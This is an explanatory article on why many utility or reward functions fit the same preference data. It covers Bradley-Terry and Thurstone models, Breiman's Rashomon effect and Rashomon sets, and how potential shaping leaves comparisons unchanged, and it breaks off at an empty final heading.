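# Interpreting learned utilities when many reward functions fit the preference data equally well

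## What does it mean to learn a utility from preferences and read it as the truth?

Preference learning means estimating numerical scores for a set of options from preference data, which are records of which of two or more options a person or an AI system chose or judged better. The scores form a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to more preferred outcomes. Economists estimate such scores to study demand, psychologists to measure taste and perception, sports bodies to rank players, and AI developers to steer language models towards answers that people like.

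Several different utility functions usually fit the same preference data about equally well. This is called multiplicity, and when the well-fitting functions give different explanations of the choices, it is what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. People often read learned utilities as a measurement of what the chooser really values and how much. But only some conclusions about those values hold under every function that fits, and the rest depend on which function the analyst happened to pick.

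### From comparisons to numbers

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, describe the typical record as a triplet containing a context (say, a question to a chatbot), the winning response and the losing response. Researchers like this format because people find it much easier to say which of two things is better than to give either one a calibrated score. Collection methods vary. Lambert, in *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, shows an eight-point scale without ties that Anthropic used for early Claude models, and a ChatGPT screen that showed ordinary users two answers side by side. Almost every developer then reduces the judgment to "chosen" and "rejected", which discards any record of how strongly the rater felt before the model is fitted.

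To get from wins and losses to numbers, the analyst needs a choice model: an assumed rule that turns utilities into choices, including errors. The most common is the Bradley-Terry model. Ernst Zermelo devised it in the 1920s to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, recount. Writing u(A) for the utility of option A, the formula is:

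P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B)))

When A and B have equal utilities, the probability of preferring A is one half. It rises to 0.731 if A's utility is higher by 1, 0.881 if it is higher by 2, and 0.993 if it is higher by 5. The logarithm of the odds of preferring A to B equals A's utility minus B's.

The psychologist Louis Thurstone had proposed a model similar to Bradley-Terry in 1927. In his model, the chooser's impression of each option equals its utility plus random noise, and the chooser picks whichever option makes the stronger impression at that moment. Thurstone assumed that the noise follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. If the noise instead follows the lopsided Gumbel distribution, the model gives exactly the Bradley-Terry formula.

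Fitting usually means finding the utilities with the maximum likelihood, which is the probability that the choice model would produce the recorded choices given those utilities. Suppose A beats B in three comparisons out of four. If A and B have equal utilities, that exact sequence of results has a probability of 0.0625. If A's utility is higher by 1, the probability is 0.105, and if it is higher by 2, the probability is 0.081. The probability peaks when A's utility is higher by 1.10, where the model gives A a three-in-four chance of winning each comparison.

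When there are many options, a computer climbs to the peak in small steps. The Stanford lecture slides *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* explain each step in terms of surprise. For each comparison, the program subtracts the predicted probability of a win from the actual result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss), then moves the two utilities apart or together in proportion to the difference. An upset therefore moves them much more than an expected win does. The Elo system for chess ratings makes the same adjustment after each game.

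### Three answers and several sets of utilities

Suppose a chooser compares three answers to the same question, A, B and C, and we know exactly how often it picks each answer over each of the others in the long run. It prefers A to B with probability 0.731, B to C with probability 0.731, and A to C with probability 0.881.

Utilities of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, or (2, 1, 0), reproduce all three probabilities. Not every set of three probabilities can be reproduced this way, because Bradley-Terry odds multiply along a chain, as Hamilton and colleagues show. Odds of 2.72 to 1 for A over B and 2.72 to 1 for B over C imply odds of 7.39 to 1 for A over C, a probability of 0.881. If the chooser had picked A over C only 70% of the time, no Bradley-Terry utilities would have fitted exactly.

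But (102, 101, 100) fits just as well, because the formula uses only the differences between utilities, and those have not changed. So does (4, 2, 0), if the analyst assumes that the chooser is half as sensitive to differences in utility. The formula then divides each difference by 2, so the predictions are exactly the same.

| Sentence | (2, 1, 0) | (102, 101, 100) | (4, 2, 0), half sensitivity |
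|---|---|---|---|
| The chooser prefers A to B | true | true | true |
| The chooser takes A over C about 88 times in 100 | true | true | true |
| The step from C to B is as large as the step from B to A | true | true | true |
| A is worth twice B | true | false | true |
| C is worth nothing | true | false | true |
| A is 2 units better than C | true | true | false |

The sentences in the top half of the table are invariant within this group of functions, meaning their truth does not depend on which function the analyst writes down. Unlike the two above it, the sentence about equal steps relies on the same rule turning differences into probabilities for every pair. "A is worth twice B" is not invariant, because under (102, 101, 100) A is worth about 1% more than B, and no fact about the chooser favours one description over the other.

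*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that a single Bradley-Terry reward has no probabilistic meaning of its own, so a developer who wants to know how likely an answer is to be correct needs a separate calibration step. B's utility of 1 is informative only when compared with A's 2 or C's 0.

### Where the multiplicity comes from

The three sets of utilities in the table are exactly equivalent because they give every possible comparison the same probability. No number of further choices among A, B and C would help the analyst distinguish between them. Statisticians call a quantity identified when unlimited data of a given kind would fix it uniquely, under stated assumptions. Bradley-Terry data identify the differences between utilities if the analyst fixes the chooser's sensitivity in advance, but they never identify the utilities' absolute level.

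Analysts deal with this by normalising, which means picking one function out of many equivalent ones by convention. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, list the two usual choices: make the utilities sum to zero, or set one option's utility to zero. Gao (2026) notes that economists modelling consumer demand often give zero utility to the "outside option" of buying none of the products, and that in yes-or-no choice models they fix the variance of the random error at one. These conventions are sensible, but they mean that the analyst chose the zero and the unit in a published table of utilities.

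Exact equivalence gets worse when the numbers attach to steps instead of outcomes. A reward function assigns a number to each single step of behaviour, and the sum of those numbers, with later steps usually discounted, values a whole course of behaviour. In the standard set-up, which Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes, the reward depends on the current state and the action taken in it. Picture a delivery robot that loses 1 point per metre and gains 50 on arrival. Leaving discounting aside, a 20-metre route is worth 30 and a 35-metre route 15. Someone who compares whole routes responds to those totals, and many ways of spreading points over the steps produce the same totals; there are theorems on exactly which changes of this kind comparisons cannot reveal. (The "reward model" used to train a chatbot normally scores a complete answer, so despite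 its name it works like a utility function over answers.)

Limited data are a more ordinary problem, and collecting more usually fixes it. If A beats B in 7 comparisons out of 10, the usual approximate 95% interval for A's lead in utility runs from −0.5 to 2.2, so B might even be the better answer. With 731 wins in 1,000, the interval shrinks to between 0.86 and 1.14. But more data don't always help. Fang and colleagues point out that an option which wins every one of its comparisons has no finite estimate, because raising its utility always raises the likelihood a bit further. A penalty on large utilities makes the estimate finite, but its size then depends heavily on the strength of the penalty.

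Learned utilities are comparable only between items connected by a chain of comparisons. *ResponseRank* (2025) inherits this limit from Bradley-Terry, even though its method also uses information about the strength of preferences. If raters compare poems only with poems and recipes only with recipes, adding 50 to every poem's utility doesn't change how well the utilities fit the data. A few comparisons between poems and recipes would help in a way that more comparisons within each group would not.

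The learned utilities also depend on the choice model. Fitting Thurstone's model to the first two probabilities in the example, both 0.731, makes each step 0.616 standard deviations of the noise in a comparison, which puts A 1.232 ahead of C. Under the normal curve, that lead gives a probability of about 0.891 that A is chosen over C, compared with 0.881 under Bradley-Terry. Even an analyst who knew the other two probabilities exactly would need something like 4,000 comparisons of A with C to separate the models by two standard errors. Hamilton and colleagues say that the two fitted models are usually very similar in practice. Yet for the same chooser, the utilities are (2, 1, 0) under Bradley-Terry and roughly (1.23, 0.62, 0) under Thurstone.

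That disagreement is mild, since both models treat the choices as noisy reports of a single underlying scale. Other rival models differ on what the scale measures. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers choosers who do not weigh everything in front of them and fall back on defaults, such as a liking for familiar formats or concise answers. Bradley-Terry scores can represent such a default perfectly. Suppose that A has a familiar layout and B and C do not. The utilities (2, 1, 0) fit if A's content earns it the full 2 points. They fit equally well if A's content earns nothing and the layout adds 2, in which case a chooser who looked past the layout would put B first. Without further restrictions on what counts as reward, attention or default, the choices cannot distinguish the two accounts. So even "the chooser prefers A to B", the safest sentence in the table, is rather less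 safe as a statement about considered judgment than as a statement about choices.

Sometimes no Bradley-Terry utilities fit, as when a chooser has rock-paper-scissors preferences. Fang and colleagues explain why milder failures should be common. Ten options have 45 pairwise probabilities, but the model has only nine free parameters to match them. A mismatch between the assumed choice model and how the choices were actually made is called misspecification. The fitting program will return utilities anyway. Pukdee and colleagues prove that these belong to the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true choice probabilities, where closeness gives more weight to pairs that appear more often in the data. Two laboratories could therefore study the same chooser, ask about the same options in different proportions, and publish different utilities without either making a mistake.

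*Why are there many equally good models?* (Parikh, 2026) sorts the causes of multiplicity in statistics in general into statistical, structural and procedural ones. Limited data is a statistical cause, and exact equivalence is a structural one. For utilities, the choice model deserves separate treatment because only it connects the utilities to the choices.

### Predicting, guiding and explaining

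How much this ambiguity matters depends on what the utilities are used for. One use is predicting which of two answers the next user will pick, or which of two players will win. Exactly equivalent functions make the same predictions, and Thurstone's model will predict nearly as well as Bradley-Terry. The analyst can also test the fitted utilities by holding back some comparisons and seeing how well the utilities predict them.

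Learned utilities are also used to guide systems. Chatbot developers train a reward model on human comparisons and then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) offer a smaller and more transparent example in *The Missing Coefficients*. They start with a library of language models, each trained to do well on one measure of quality, and use a person's choices between outputs to estimate how much weight that person gives to each measure. They then use these weights to blend the models. Doubling both the weights and the temperature (a parameter for how insensitive the chooser is) would leave every choice probability unchanged, just as with (4, 2, 0), so they require the weights to sum to one.

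After 100 comparisons from each simulated user, the personalised blend beat an equal blend in 91.7% of decided cases for summaries of radiology reports, 77.1% for image captions and 64.3% for stories. These results are evidence that the weights are useful, but it is harder to say whether the weights are accurate. Shen and colleagues' estimates varied less between samples of feedback than plain maximum-likelihood estimates did, yet the simulated users often preferred outputs from the maximum-likelihood blends. The researchers also state that accurate weights make the best blend only under an additional assumption about how blending works.

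The third use of a learned utility is to explain the chooser, and reading the numbers as ground truth belongs to this use. Someone who says that a person or a language model "values A twice as much as B" is describing what goes on inside the chooser rather than predicting its choices. Rawat contrasts an "inference culture" in economics, which aims to understand the world, with a "control culture" in reinforcement learning, which aims to act in it. Economists in the first tradition routinely worry about whether they can use the data to distinguish the true model from observationally equivalent ones. People can easily lose sight of that concern when they move a fitted reward from one tradition to the other, particularly in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), an approach that defines values in terms of preferences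 dominates theory and practice in that field. Lambert calls a learned reward model a "moving, noisy proxy".

Fixing the sensitivity at one gives a unit of utility a definite meaning, which is a reasonable defence of the literal reading. A lead of 1 then multiplies the odds of being chosen by 2.72. But the unit measures how reliably the chooser picks one thing over another, which need not track how much the chooser cares. A shopper facing two identical jars of jam, one of them ten pence cheaper, will take the cheaper jar almost every time. Bradley-Terry therefore puts a wide gap between the jars' utilities, even though the choice hardly matters to the shopper.

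A good fit also doesn't show that anyone was valuing anything. Hamilton and colleagues collect processes that obey the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. In one, two teams score at random, each at its own constant rate, and the first to score wins. The "utilities" are then the logarithms of the scoring rates. Pukdee and colleagues prove something similar for preference data. If one program generates all the "good" responses and another independently generates all the "bad" ones, Bradley-Terry fits the resulting pairs perfectly, even though no one compared the responses. A response's score is then the logarithm of how much more likely the first program was to write it than the second.

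## What did Breiman conclude from the multiplicity of good models?

A model can fit data well without describing the process that produced them. Leo Breiman, a Berkeley statistician who had worked for thirteen years as a consultant on problems such as predicting the next day's ozone level, made this point in "Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures" (2001). He pictured nature as a black box that turns input variables into responses, and described two ways of dealing with the box. Data modellers assume a formula for its inside, estimate the formula's coefficients and read them as information about nature. Algorithmic modellers treat the inside as unknown and look for any procedure, such as a neural network, that predicts the responses well. Breiman put 98% of statisticians in the first culture and argued that their approach had led to questionable scientific conclusions.

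### Why a good fit settles so little

Breiman's argument starts from what he called a truism, that when an analyst fits a model and draws conclusions from it, "the conclusions are about the model's mechanism, and not about nature's mechanism." In his example, a study of sex discrimination in faculty pay, a statistician fitted a linear equation that predicted salary from gender and 25 measures of academic performance. The gender coefficient was significant at the 5% level, and people accepted this as strong evidence of discrimination. But the significance test assumes that salaries follow a linear equation with random noise, and Breiman complained that analysts of the time rarely checked whether their data could have arisen that way.

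Standard checks of a model's fit can miss serious errors. Breiman simulated data with seven input variables and a controlled amount of curvature, and the standard goodness-of-fit tests did not reject a straight-line model until the curvature was extreme. The reason, according to theoretical work by Bickel, Ritov and Stoker, is that a test for every kind of misfit at once has little power to detect any particular kind. Plots of the model's errors are no better when there are many variables. William Cleveland, a pioneer of such plots, admitted at a Berkeley seminar in 1993 that they could not uncover lack of fit in more than four or five dimensions.

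Suppose two statisticians fit different models to the same data. Both models pass the usual checks, yet they give different pictures of how nature works. The checks are pass-or-fail, so they cannot rank the models that pass. Breiman instead ranked models by how accurately they predicted data held back from the fitting. This measure is finer, but it still leaves some models tied or nearly tied. Breiman named this result after Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses report the same facts about a violent incident but tell very different stories about what happened.

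### The evidence for ties

Suppose an analyst has 30 variables and wants the best linear equation that uses five of them. There are about 140,000 candidates, and Breiman said many of them usually have an error within 1% of the lowest. He printed three such equations. The first uses variables 3, 8, 12, 17 and 27, the second uses 5, 6, 15, 21 and 22, and the third uses 2, 7, 8, 11 and 28. Only variable 8 appears in more than one equation, with a coefficient of −0.6 in one and −13.2 in the other. Breiman called these "possible pictures" and named no data set, so they illustrate the effect but don't show how common it is.

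His other evidence came from his own experiments, which he reported in a sentence or two each. Removing a random 2–3% of the data could produce a quite different decision tree (a model that predicts by applying a series of tests to the inputs) with almost the same error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, changing only the random starting weights. The runs produced 32 distinct solutions, which had about equal error but each gave a different picture of the data.

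Later researchers have documented the effect in real problems. *Machine Learning and Radiogenomics* cites a comparison of five gene-expression tests for breast cancer, four of which largely agreed on patients' prognosis despite using very different genes. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, fitted several kinds of model to credit records to predict loan defaults, then scrambled one variable at a time and measured how much each model's error grew. A value of 1.18 means scrambling the variable raised the error by 18%, and 1.00 means it made no difference.

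| Model | Test accuracy | Outside risk estimate | Recent credit inquiries | Revolving debt burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 1.18 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Support vector machine | 72.7% | 1.15 | 1.01 | 1.12 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.00 |

Each model's accuracy varies by about two percentage points between test samples, which is more than the models' accuracies differ from each other. Yet a lender who used logistic regression would conclude that revolving debt matters most of the three variables, while one who used the additive model would conclude that it doesn't matter at all.

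### What Breiman recommended

In his section on the Rashomon effect, Breiman suggested combining many competing models instead of choosing one. He cited a study of toxic chemicals in which researchers cut the number of input variables from 15 to 4. They fitted logistic regressions to many random resamples of the data and pooled the predictions, a technique called bagging. The pooled model was more stable and significantly more accurate than a single four-variable model. Breiman called this approach "one possible fix" and added that the effect of multiplicity on conclusions "needs serious attention". He did not advise analysts to report the whole set of good models, either in that section or in his rejoinder to the paper's critics.

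Later in the paper, Breiman recommends more broadly that analysts first find the most accurate predictor, however complicated, and then extract information from it. He tried this on the records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom had died. Predicting that everyone would survive gave an error rate of 20.6%. Logistic regression reduced it to 17.4% and gave most weight to variables 7 and 11. A random forest, which takes a vote among many randomised decision trees, reduced it to 12.3%, and in that model variables 12 and 17 were the most important. A forest using only variable 12 or only variable 17 had an error rate of 14.3%, and using both did no better. The two variables were highly correlated and interchangeable.

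This explained an earlier result. Persi Diaconis and Bradley Efron had drawn 500 resamples of the same records and repeated the selection of important variables in each. None of the four variables originally selected was selected again in more than 60% of the resamples, and they warned against taking the original selection too seriously. Breiman replied that the selections had been divided between variables 12 and 17. He concluded that more accurate models give more reliable information about the underlying mechanism.

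That is sensible advice when one model predicts clearly better than another, as the forest did here. It does not help with the problem Breiman had raised earlier, in which equally accurate models imply different relationships between the variables and the outcome. Even the hepatitis forest did not settle whether variable 12 or variable 17 was the important one. In the rejoinder, Breiman conceded that "importance" still lacked a satisfactory theoretical definition.

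### The replies printed with the paper

Efron, one of four statisticians whose comments appeared with the paper, asked in what sense variables 12, 17 or 19 were important. In his resamples, 12 or 17 appeared 60% of the time and 19 appeared 59%, so the variables Breiman favoured did not stand out there. Efron also thought that prediction alone was only occasionally enough. The doctor who first analysed the hepatitis data wanted to understand the disease as well as predict deaths.

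David Cox objected to using fit as the main basis for choosing a model. He wanted models to connect with background knowledge and to have parameters with a clear meaning in the subject. One of his reasons was that people often need predictions for conditions unlike those in the data, such as how many cancers would be avoided if American doctors used X-rays 10% less. Two models that fit the existing records equally well can disagree about that, and there is little basis for choosing between them without some understanding of the process that produced the data. Breiman agreed that such questions need subject knowledge, but he disagreed with what he took to be Cox's view that every problem needs a data model.

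Bruce Hoadley, who built credit scores at the company Fair, Isaac, had seen the Rashomon effect in his own work. He had 36 characteristics of borrowers to choose from, and every model that used between 27 and 36 of them did equally well on test data. His conclusion about variable importance went further than Breiman's. His experience suggested that if a variable matters a great deal in an accurate black box, a good analyst could build an equally accurate one without that variable, so that its importance would be zero. If so, a variable's importance is specific to a model, and we can only draw conclusions about the variable itself by looking across models.

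Emanuel Parzen, the fourth discussant, attributed the problem partly to correlated inputs, which serve as proxies for each other and make several regressions fit equally well. He wanted analysts to test for such dependence routinely.

### From one good model to the set of them

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, turned the Rashomon effect into a recommendation about reporting. They proposed that analysts study every model that predicts nearly as well as possible and report the range of importance a variable has among them. They called this collection a Rashomon set and defined it as follows:

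R(ε) = { f in F : E[L(f, Z)] ≤ E[L(f_ref, Z)] + ε }

The model class F contains all the models under consideration. The loss L measures how badly a model f predicts a case Z, and E is the average over the whole population. The reference model f_ref is the benchmark, and ε is the extra error the analyst will tolerate. In Breiman's example, F would be all five-variable linear equations, L the squared error, f_ref the best equation, and ε 1% of that equation's error.

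The best model in the class would be the ideal benchmark, but identifying it would require unlimited data. Fisher and colleagues therefore let the analyst fix a benchmark in advance, such as a flowchart that a hospital already uses. Since no model in the class beats the best one, a set built around any benchmark from the class contains the set built around the best model with the same margin. In practice, the analyst estimates the set by replacing the population average with a sample average.

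*Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) points out that the Rashomon set depends on the choice of loss function and data set as well as on the choice of model class and margin. In *Systemizing Multiplicity*, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) reviewed 80 papers on the subject and found that most formal definitions compare models on loss alone. They prefer a definition that allows several criteria, each with its own margin, because developers rarely pick a model for its accuracy only. A report of a Rashomon set is therefore incomplete unless it states the class, loss, data and margin.

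A variable's range of importance can show that no good model in the class relies much on it, if even the highest value is low, or that every good model does, if even the lowest value is high. Fisher and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict reoffending, and concluded that race, sex and their likely proxies were probably not the dominant factors in it. Because they could not inspect COMPAS itself, they had to assume that their class contained at least one accurate model that relied on those variables as much as COMPAS does. Rudin and colleagues describe newer algorithms that can list every good model in some simple classes.

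### Three later readings of Breiman

D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, doubts that averaging solves the problem. He and his colleagues had trained several copies each of image classifiers, language models and medical systems, usually varying only the random starting weights. Copies of the same model were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but their results varied far more, sometimes ten times as much, on "stress tests" such as pixelated images or a change in the gender of a pronoun. Averaging the copies often helped, but when their results varied a great deal, the average could do worse than the best single copy. D'Amour compares this to averaging contradictory accounts of cause and effect that fit the same data, which rarely gives the right answer. He recommends stating more exactly what the model is for, adding subject knowledge and collecting better data.

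D'Amour's examples also weaken Breiman's link between accuracy and insight. He argues that models came to resemble nature less as they predicted better, because neural networks became very accurate on images partly by using cues that people cannot see or don't rely on.

Kass (2021) argues in *The Two Cultures* that Breiman asked too much of models. For Kass, a statistical model describes regularity and variation for a particular purpose, and an analyst can use it without claiming that it reproduces nature's mechanism. Kass thinks analysts should look for ways their conclusions could fail, and gives the example of Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace, who used word counts to decide whether Alexander Hamilton or James Madison had written twelve disputed essays in *The Federalist*. They checked whether a few words were driving the result, allowed for errors in the data and compared their answer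 with those from simpler methods. Madison remained the more likely author of all twelve. Kass reports this without the numerical odds because, in his experience, usually only the qualitative finding survives in science.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, accepts the effect but rejects another of Breiman's lessons, that accurate models generally have to be complicated. Rudin argues that if a great many models predict well, some of them are probably simple. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022) supply the theory behind this argument. If simple models are scattered throughout the space of all models, so that every complicated model has a simple one nearby, then a large enough region of good models must contain some simple ones.

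Randomness in the outcomes tends to make the region large. Complicated models become prone to fitting noise in the data, so analysts choose a simpler class of models, and a larger share of that class performs about equally well. Rudin limits the claim to noisy problems in tabular data, such as predicting loan defaults or reoffending. Complex neural networks do perform better in image recognition, where the labels aren't random because a picture of a chair always shows a chair.

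Hoadley had told Breiman much the same in 2001. Hoadley's simple scorecard had slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman replied that Fair, Isaac's method was an exception, whereas Rudin considers it the norm. Rudin attributes the disagreement to the simple models Breiman used, which were linear equations and trees grown by the shortcuts that 1984 computers could manage. Modern programs can search directly for the best small tree. On the loan data, a tree with seven end points reaches about 72% accuracy, close to that of every model in the table.

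If large Rashomon sets usually contain simple models, that helps anyone who needs a readable model, but it also means that finding a simple model that fits is weak evidence that the process behind the data is simple. Rudin likewise separates the question of whether a simple model fits from the question of whether the underlying process is simple, and prefers to investigate causes by methods that do not depend on any single fitted model.

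### From regression variables to utilities

Much of Breiman's argument carries over to utilities. An analyst who fits the Bradley-Terry model and says what the chooser values is drawing a conclusion about the model's mechanism. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) gives an example. Suppose people compare short clips of behaviour, and the usual fitting procedure turns their choices into a list of numbers. If they prefer the clip with the higher total reward, the numbers are the rewards of each step. If they prefer the clip that departs less from the best possible behaviour, the numbers are roughly how much worse each step is than the best one available.

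Weak tests are a problem here too. In the three-answer example, it would take thousands of comparisons to tell Bradley-Terry from Thurstone. Preference data are also noisy in Rudin's sense. If a chooser picks A over B 73% of the time, even the best possible predictor will be wrong 27% of the time, so we should expect many models to do about equally well.

Programs can even behave identically while their inner workings differ. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) describes training several decision-making programs to imitate the same expert. The researchers verified that the programs behaved identically, so any remaining differences were internal.

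The analogy is strained because regression variables are observed, while an analyst has to infer utilities from choices through a choice model. Variables 12 and 17 are in the hepatitis patients' records whichever model the analyst prefers. A doctor can measure them again, and an analyst can scramble one variable's values and see how much less accurate the predictions become. The analogy is closer when the utility is a weighted sum of observed features, such as an answer's length and its number of factual errors. The analyst can then measure how much each feature helps predict the choices, although the scale of the weights is still a matter of convention.

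Like the scale of a utility, the size of a regression coefficient depends on a choice of unit, since the coefficient for age is twelve times larger per year than per month. But everyone knows what a year is, and utility has no such familiar unit. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) therefore shifted and rescaled the learned rewards to run from 0 to 1 before measuring how well they recovered a simulated person's rewards, so that differences of convention would not be counted as mistakes.

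Convention also affects the Rashomon set. Suppose that A beats B in 73.1% of an unlimited number of comparisons, and measure error by the average of −log(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the choice actually made. With the sensitivity fixed at one, the lowest possible error is 0.582, and every pair of utilities in which A leads by between about 0.76 and 1.25 comes within 1% of it. The range of this lead is meaningful, but the range of A's utility alone depends on how the analyst normalises the utilities. With no normalisation, A's utility can be any number, because (102, 101) fits exactly as well as (2, 1). If the analyst sets B to zero, A's utility ranges from 0.76 to 1.25. Setting A to zero instead moves all the apparent uncertainty to B. Importance ranges of the kind Fisher and colleagues report avoid this problem, because scrambling a variable has the same effect on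 the error whatever units the variable is in.

Breiman's fix of averaging models needs similar care. The utilities (2, 1, 0) at full sensitivity and (4, 2, 0) at half sensitivity both give the correct probability, 0.881, that A is chosen over C. Averaging the two sets of utilities gives (3, 1.5, 0), which implies an incorrect probability at either sensitivity, 0.953 at full and 0.818 at half. Averaging the predicted probabilities would keep 0.881, as would converting both sets to the same unit before averaging them.

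Finally, the analyst has more control over the data. The mix of comparisons can change the best-fitting utilities, as it did for the two laboratories studying the same chooser, and *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also proves this. The mix can change the whole Rashomon set too, because the loss that defines the set is averaged over those comparisons. Regression has a version of this problem, because one hospital's patients differ from another's. But a hospital mostly takes the patients who arrive, whereas someone collecting preference data usually decides which answers to compare.

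## Which differences between reward functions can comparisons never reveal?

Different utility or reward functions can imply the same probability for every available comparison. Comparisons cannot distinguish such functions, even if the choice model is correct, the analyst knows how noisy the chooser is, and the chooser answers every question as many times as the analyst likes.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out how large this problem is for the common kinds of data. For each kind, they group together the reward functions that would generate the same data in the long run. Even with unlimited data, an analyst can learn only which group contains the true function.

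### Single outcomes

With the same three answers A, B and C, a chooser that never makes a mistake always picks A over B, B over C and A over C. The utilities (2, 1, 0) fit these choices, and so do (100, 1, 0) and (2, 1.99, 0). The choices depend only on the order of the utilities, so the analyst cannot tell whether B is nearly as good as A or hardly better than C. Repeating the questions doesn't help, because the replies never vary.

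Choices between lotteries reveal more. Offer the chooser either B for certain or a gamble that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. A chooser who maximises expected utility (the average utility, weighted by probability) switches to the gamble when p exceeds

p* = (u(B) − u(C)) / (u(A) − u(C))

With utilities of (2, 1, 0), the switch comes at 50%. With (100, 1, 0) it comes at 1%, and with (2, 1.99, 0) at 99.5%. Adding a constant to all three utilities, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, does not change p*. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded the modern theory of expected utility, showed that these are the only changes that preserve every choice between lotteries. Similarly, the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales have different zeros and degree sizes, but if one rise in temperature is twice as large as another in Celsius, it is also twice as large in Fahrenheit.

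Noisy choices can reveal the sizes of gaps without any lotteries, provided that the analyst knows the noise. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (2026) gives the general formula. If the utility of option i is higher than that of option j by t, then

P(i over j) = ∫ F(x + t) f(x) dx

Here f is the density of the noise and F is its cumulative distribution. For each value x of the noise in the chooser's impression of i, F(x + t) is the probability that the noise in the impression of j is too small to make j seem better than i. Gumbel noise with a scale of one gives the Bradley-Terry model. An analyst who knows the noise distribution can invert the formula to calculate the gap from the observed frequency. But if the noise is three times as large as the analyst thinks, the true gaps are also three times as large as the analyst's estimates.

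The noise may also differ from one question to another. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, consider a Bradley-Terry model in which each prompt to a chatbot has its own noise level, q. The probability of preferring the first answer depends only on the gap in reward divided by q. Suppose raters prefer the better of two answers 73.1% of the time on both a question about tax law and a request for a poem. If they are three times as noisy about poetry, the reward gap between the poems is three times as large as the gap between the tax answers. Adding the same amount to the rewards of all the answers to one prompt also leaves the probabilities unchanged, as with the poems and recipes that nobody compared with each other. Without further assumptions, scores for different prompts therefore have no common zero or unit.

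### Potential shaping

When rewards are assigned to individual steps, many more changes to them leave every comparison the same. Skalse and colleagues call a whole course of behaviour a trajectory and a finite piece of one a fragment. The value of either is its return, which is the sum of the rewards of its steps, with each later step discounted by a further factor of γ.

In 1999 the computer scientists Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a way to rewrite every reward without changing which behaviour is best. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and set the potential of any state where behaviour ends to zero. Then replace the reward R for moving from s to s′ with

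R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Potential shaping changes a reward function by adding an amount when the chooser enters a state and subtracting it, adjusted for discounting, when the chooser leaves.

Suppose a path goes from a start to an intermediate state, s1, and then to the end, with a discount factor of 0.9. Reward function 1 gives 0 for the first step and 10 for the second, so the return is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Reward function 2 adjusts these rewards using a potential of 10 at s1 and zero at the start and the end. It gives 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 for the first step and 10 + 0 − 10 = 0 for the second, so the return is again 9. An analyst who reads the rewards literally will conclude from reward function 1 that the chooser values finishing, but from reward function 2 that the chooser values reaching s1 and gets nothing from finishing.

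The example has only one path, so there is nothing to compare it with. Suppose the chooser can also give up at s1, for a reward of 0 under reward function 1. Shaping must change the reward for that step too. The table shows four of the infinitely many possibilities.

| Potential of s1 | Start to s1 | s1 to end | s1 to giving up | Return from finishing | Return from giving up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
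| 0 (reward function 1) | 0 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 10 (reward function 2) | 9 | 0 | −10 | 9 | 0 |
| 20 | 18 | −10 | −20 | 9 | 0 |
| −10 | −9 | 20 | 10 | 9 | 0 |

The rewards differ even in sign, with finishing punished in the third row and reaching s1 punished in the fourth. All four functions still give the same returns, so they predict the same choices between finishing and giving up. Under each of them, finishing is worth 10 more than giving up at s1. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that shaping never changes an action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the chooser's usual behaviour in the same state, counting everything that follows. The gap of 10 at s1 is therefore the same for every reward function in this family, but whether the chooser likes finishing depends on which function is used.

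The reason the returns survive is that the potentials cancel in pairs. The credit for entering each state offsets the charge for leaving it, so only the two ends of the path remain. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the result for a path of T steps, whose return changes by

γ^T Φ(final state) − Φ(first state)

If the path ends in a state with zero potential, or continues forever with bounded potentials, the first term disappears. Every path from the same start then gains or loses the same amount, so comparisons between these paths don't change.

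According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), shaping rewards and multiplying them by a positive number corresponds exactly to shifting and rescaling returns. This is closely related to shifting and rescaling ordinary utility. But a utility function over three answers has only two numbers set by convention, its zero and its unit, while a reward function has roughly one more for every intermediate state. For a delivery robot that can be in a thousand places, the analyst can freely choose about a thousand numbers.

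Adding a constant to the reward for every step, however, can change behaviour. In the earlier example, the robot's 20-metre route was worth 30 points and its 35-metre route 15. With 2 extra points per metre, the routes are worth 70 and 85, so the robot should take the longer one. When paths can have different lengths, the zero of a reward function is therefore not a convention, unlike the zero of a utility function.

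### What each kind of comparison leaves open

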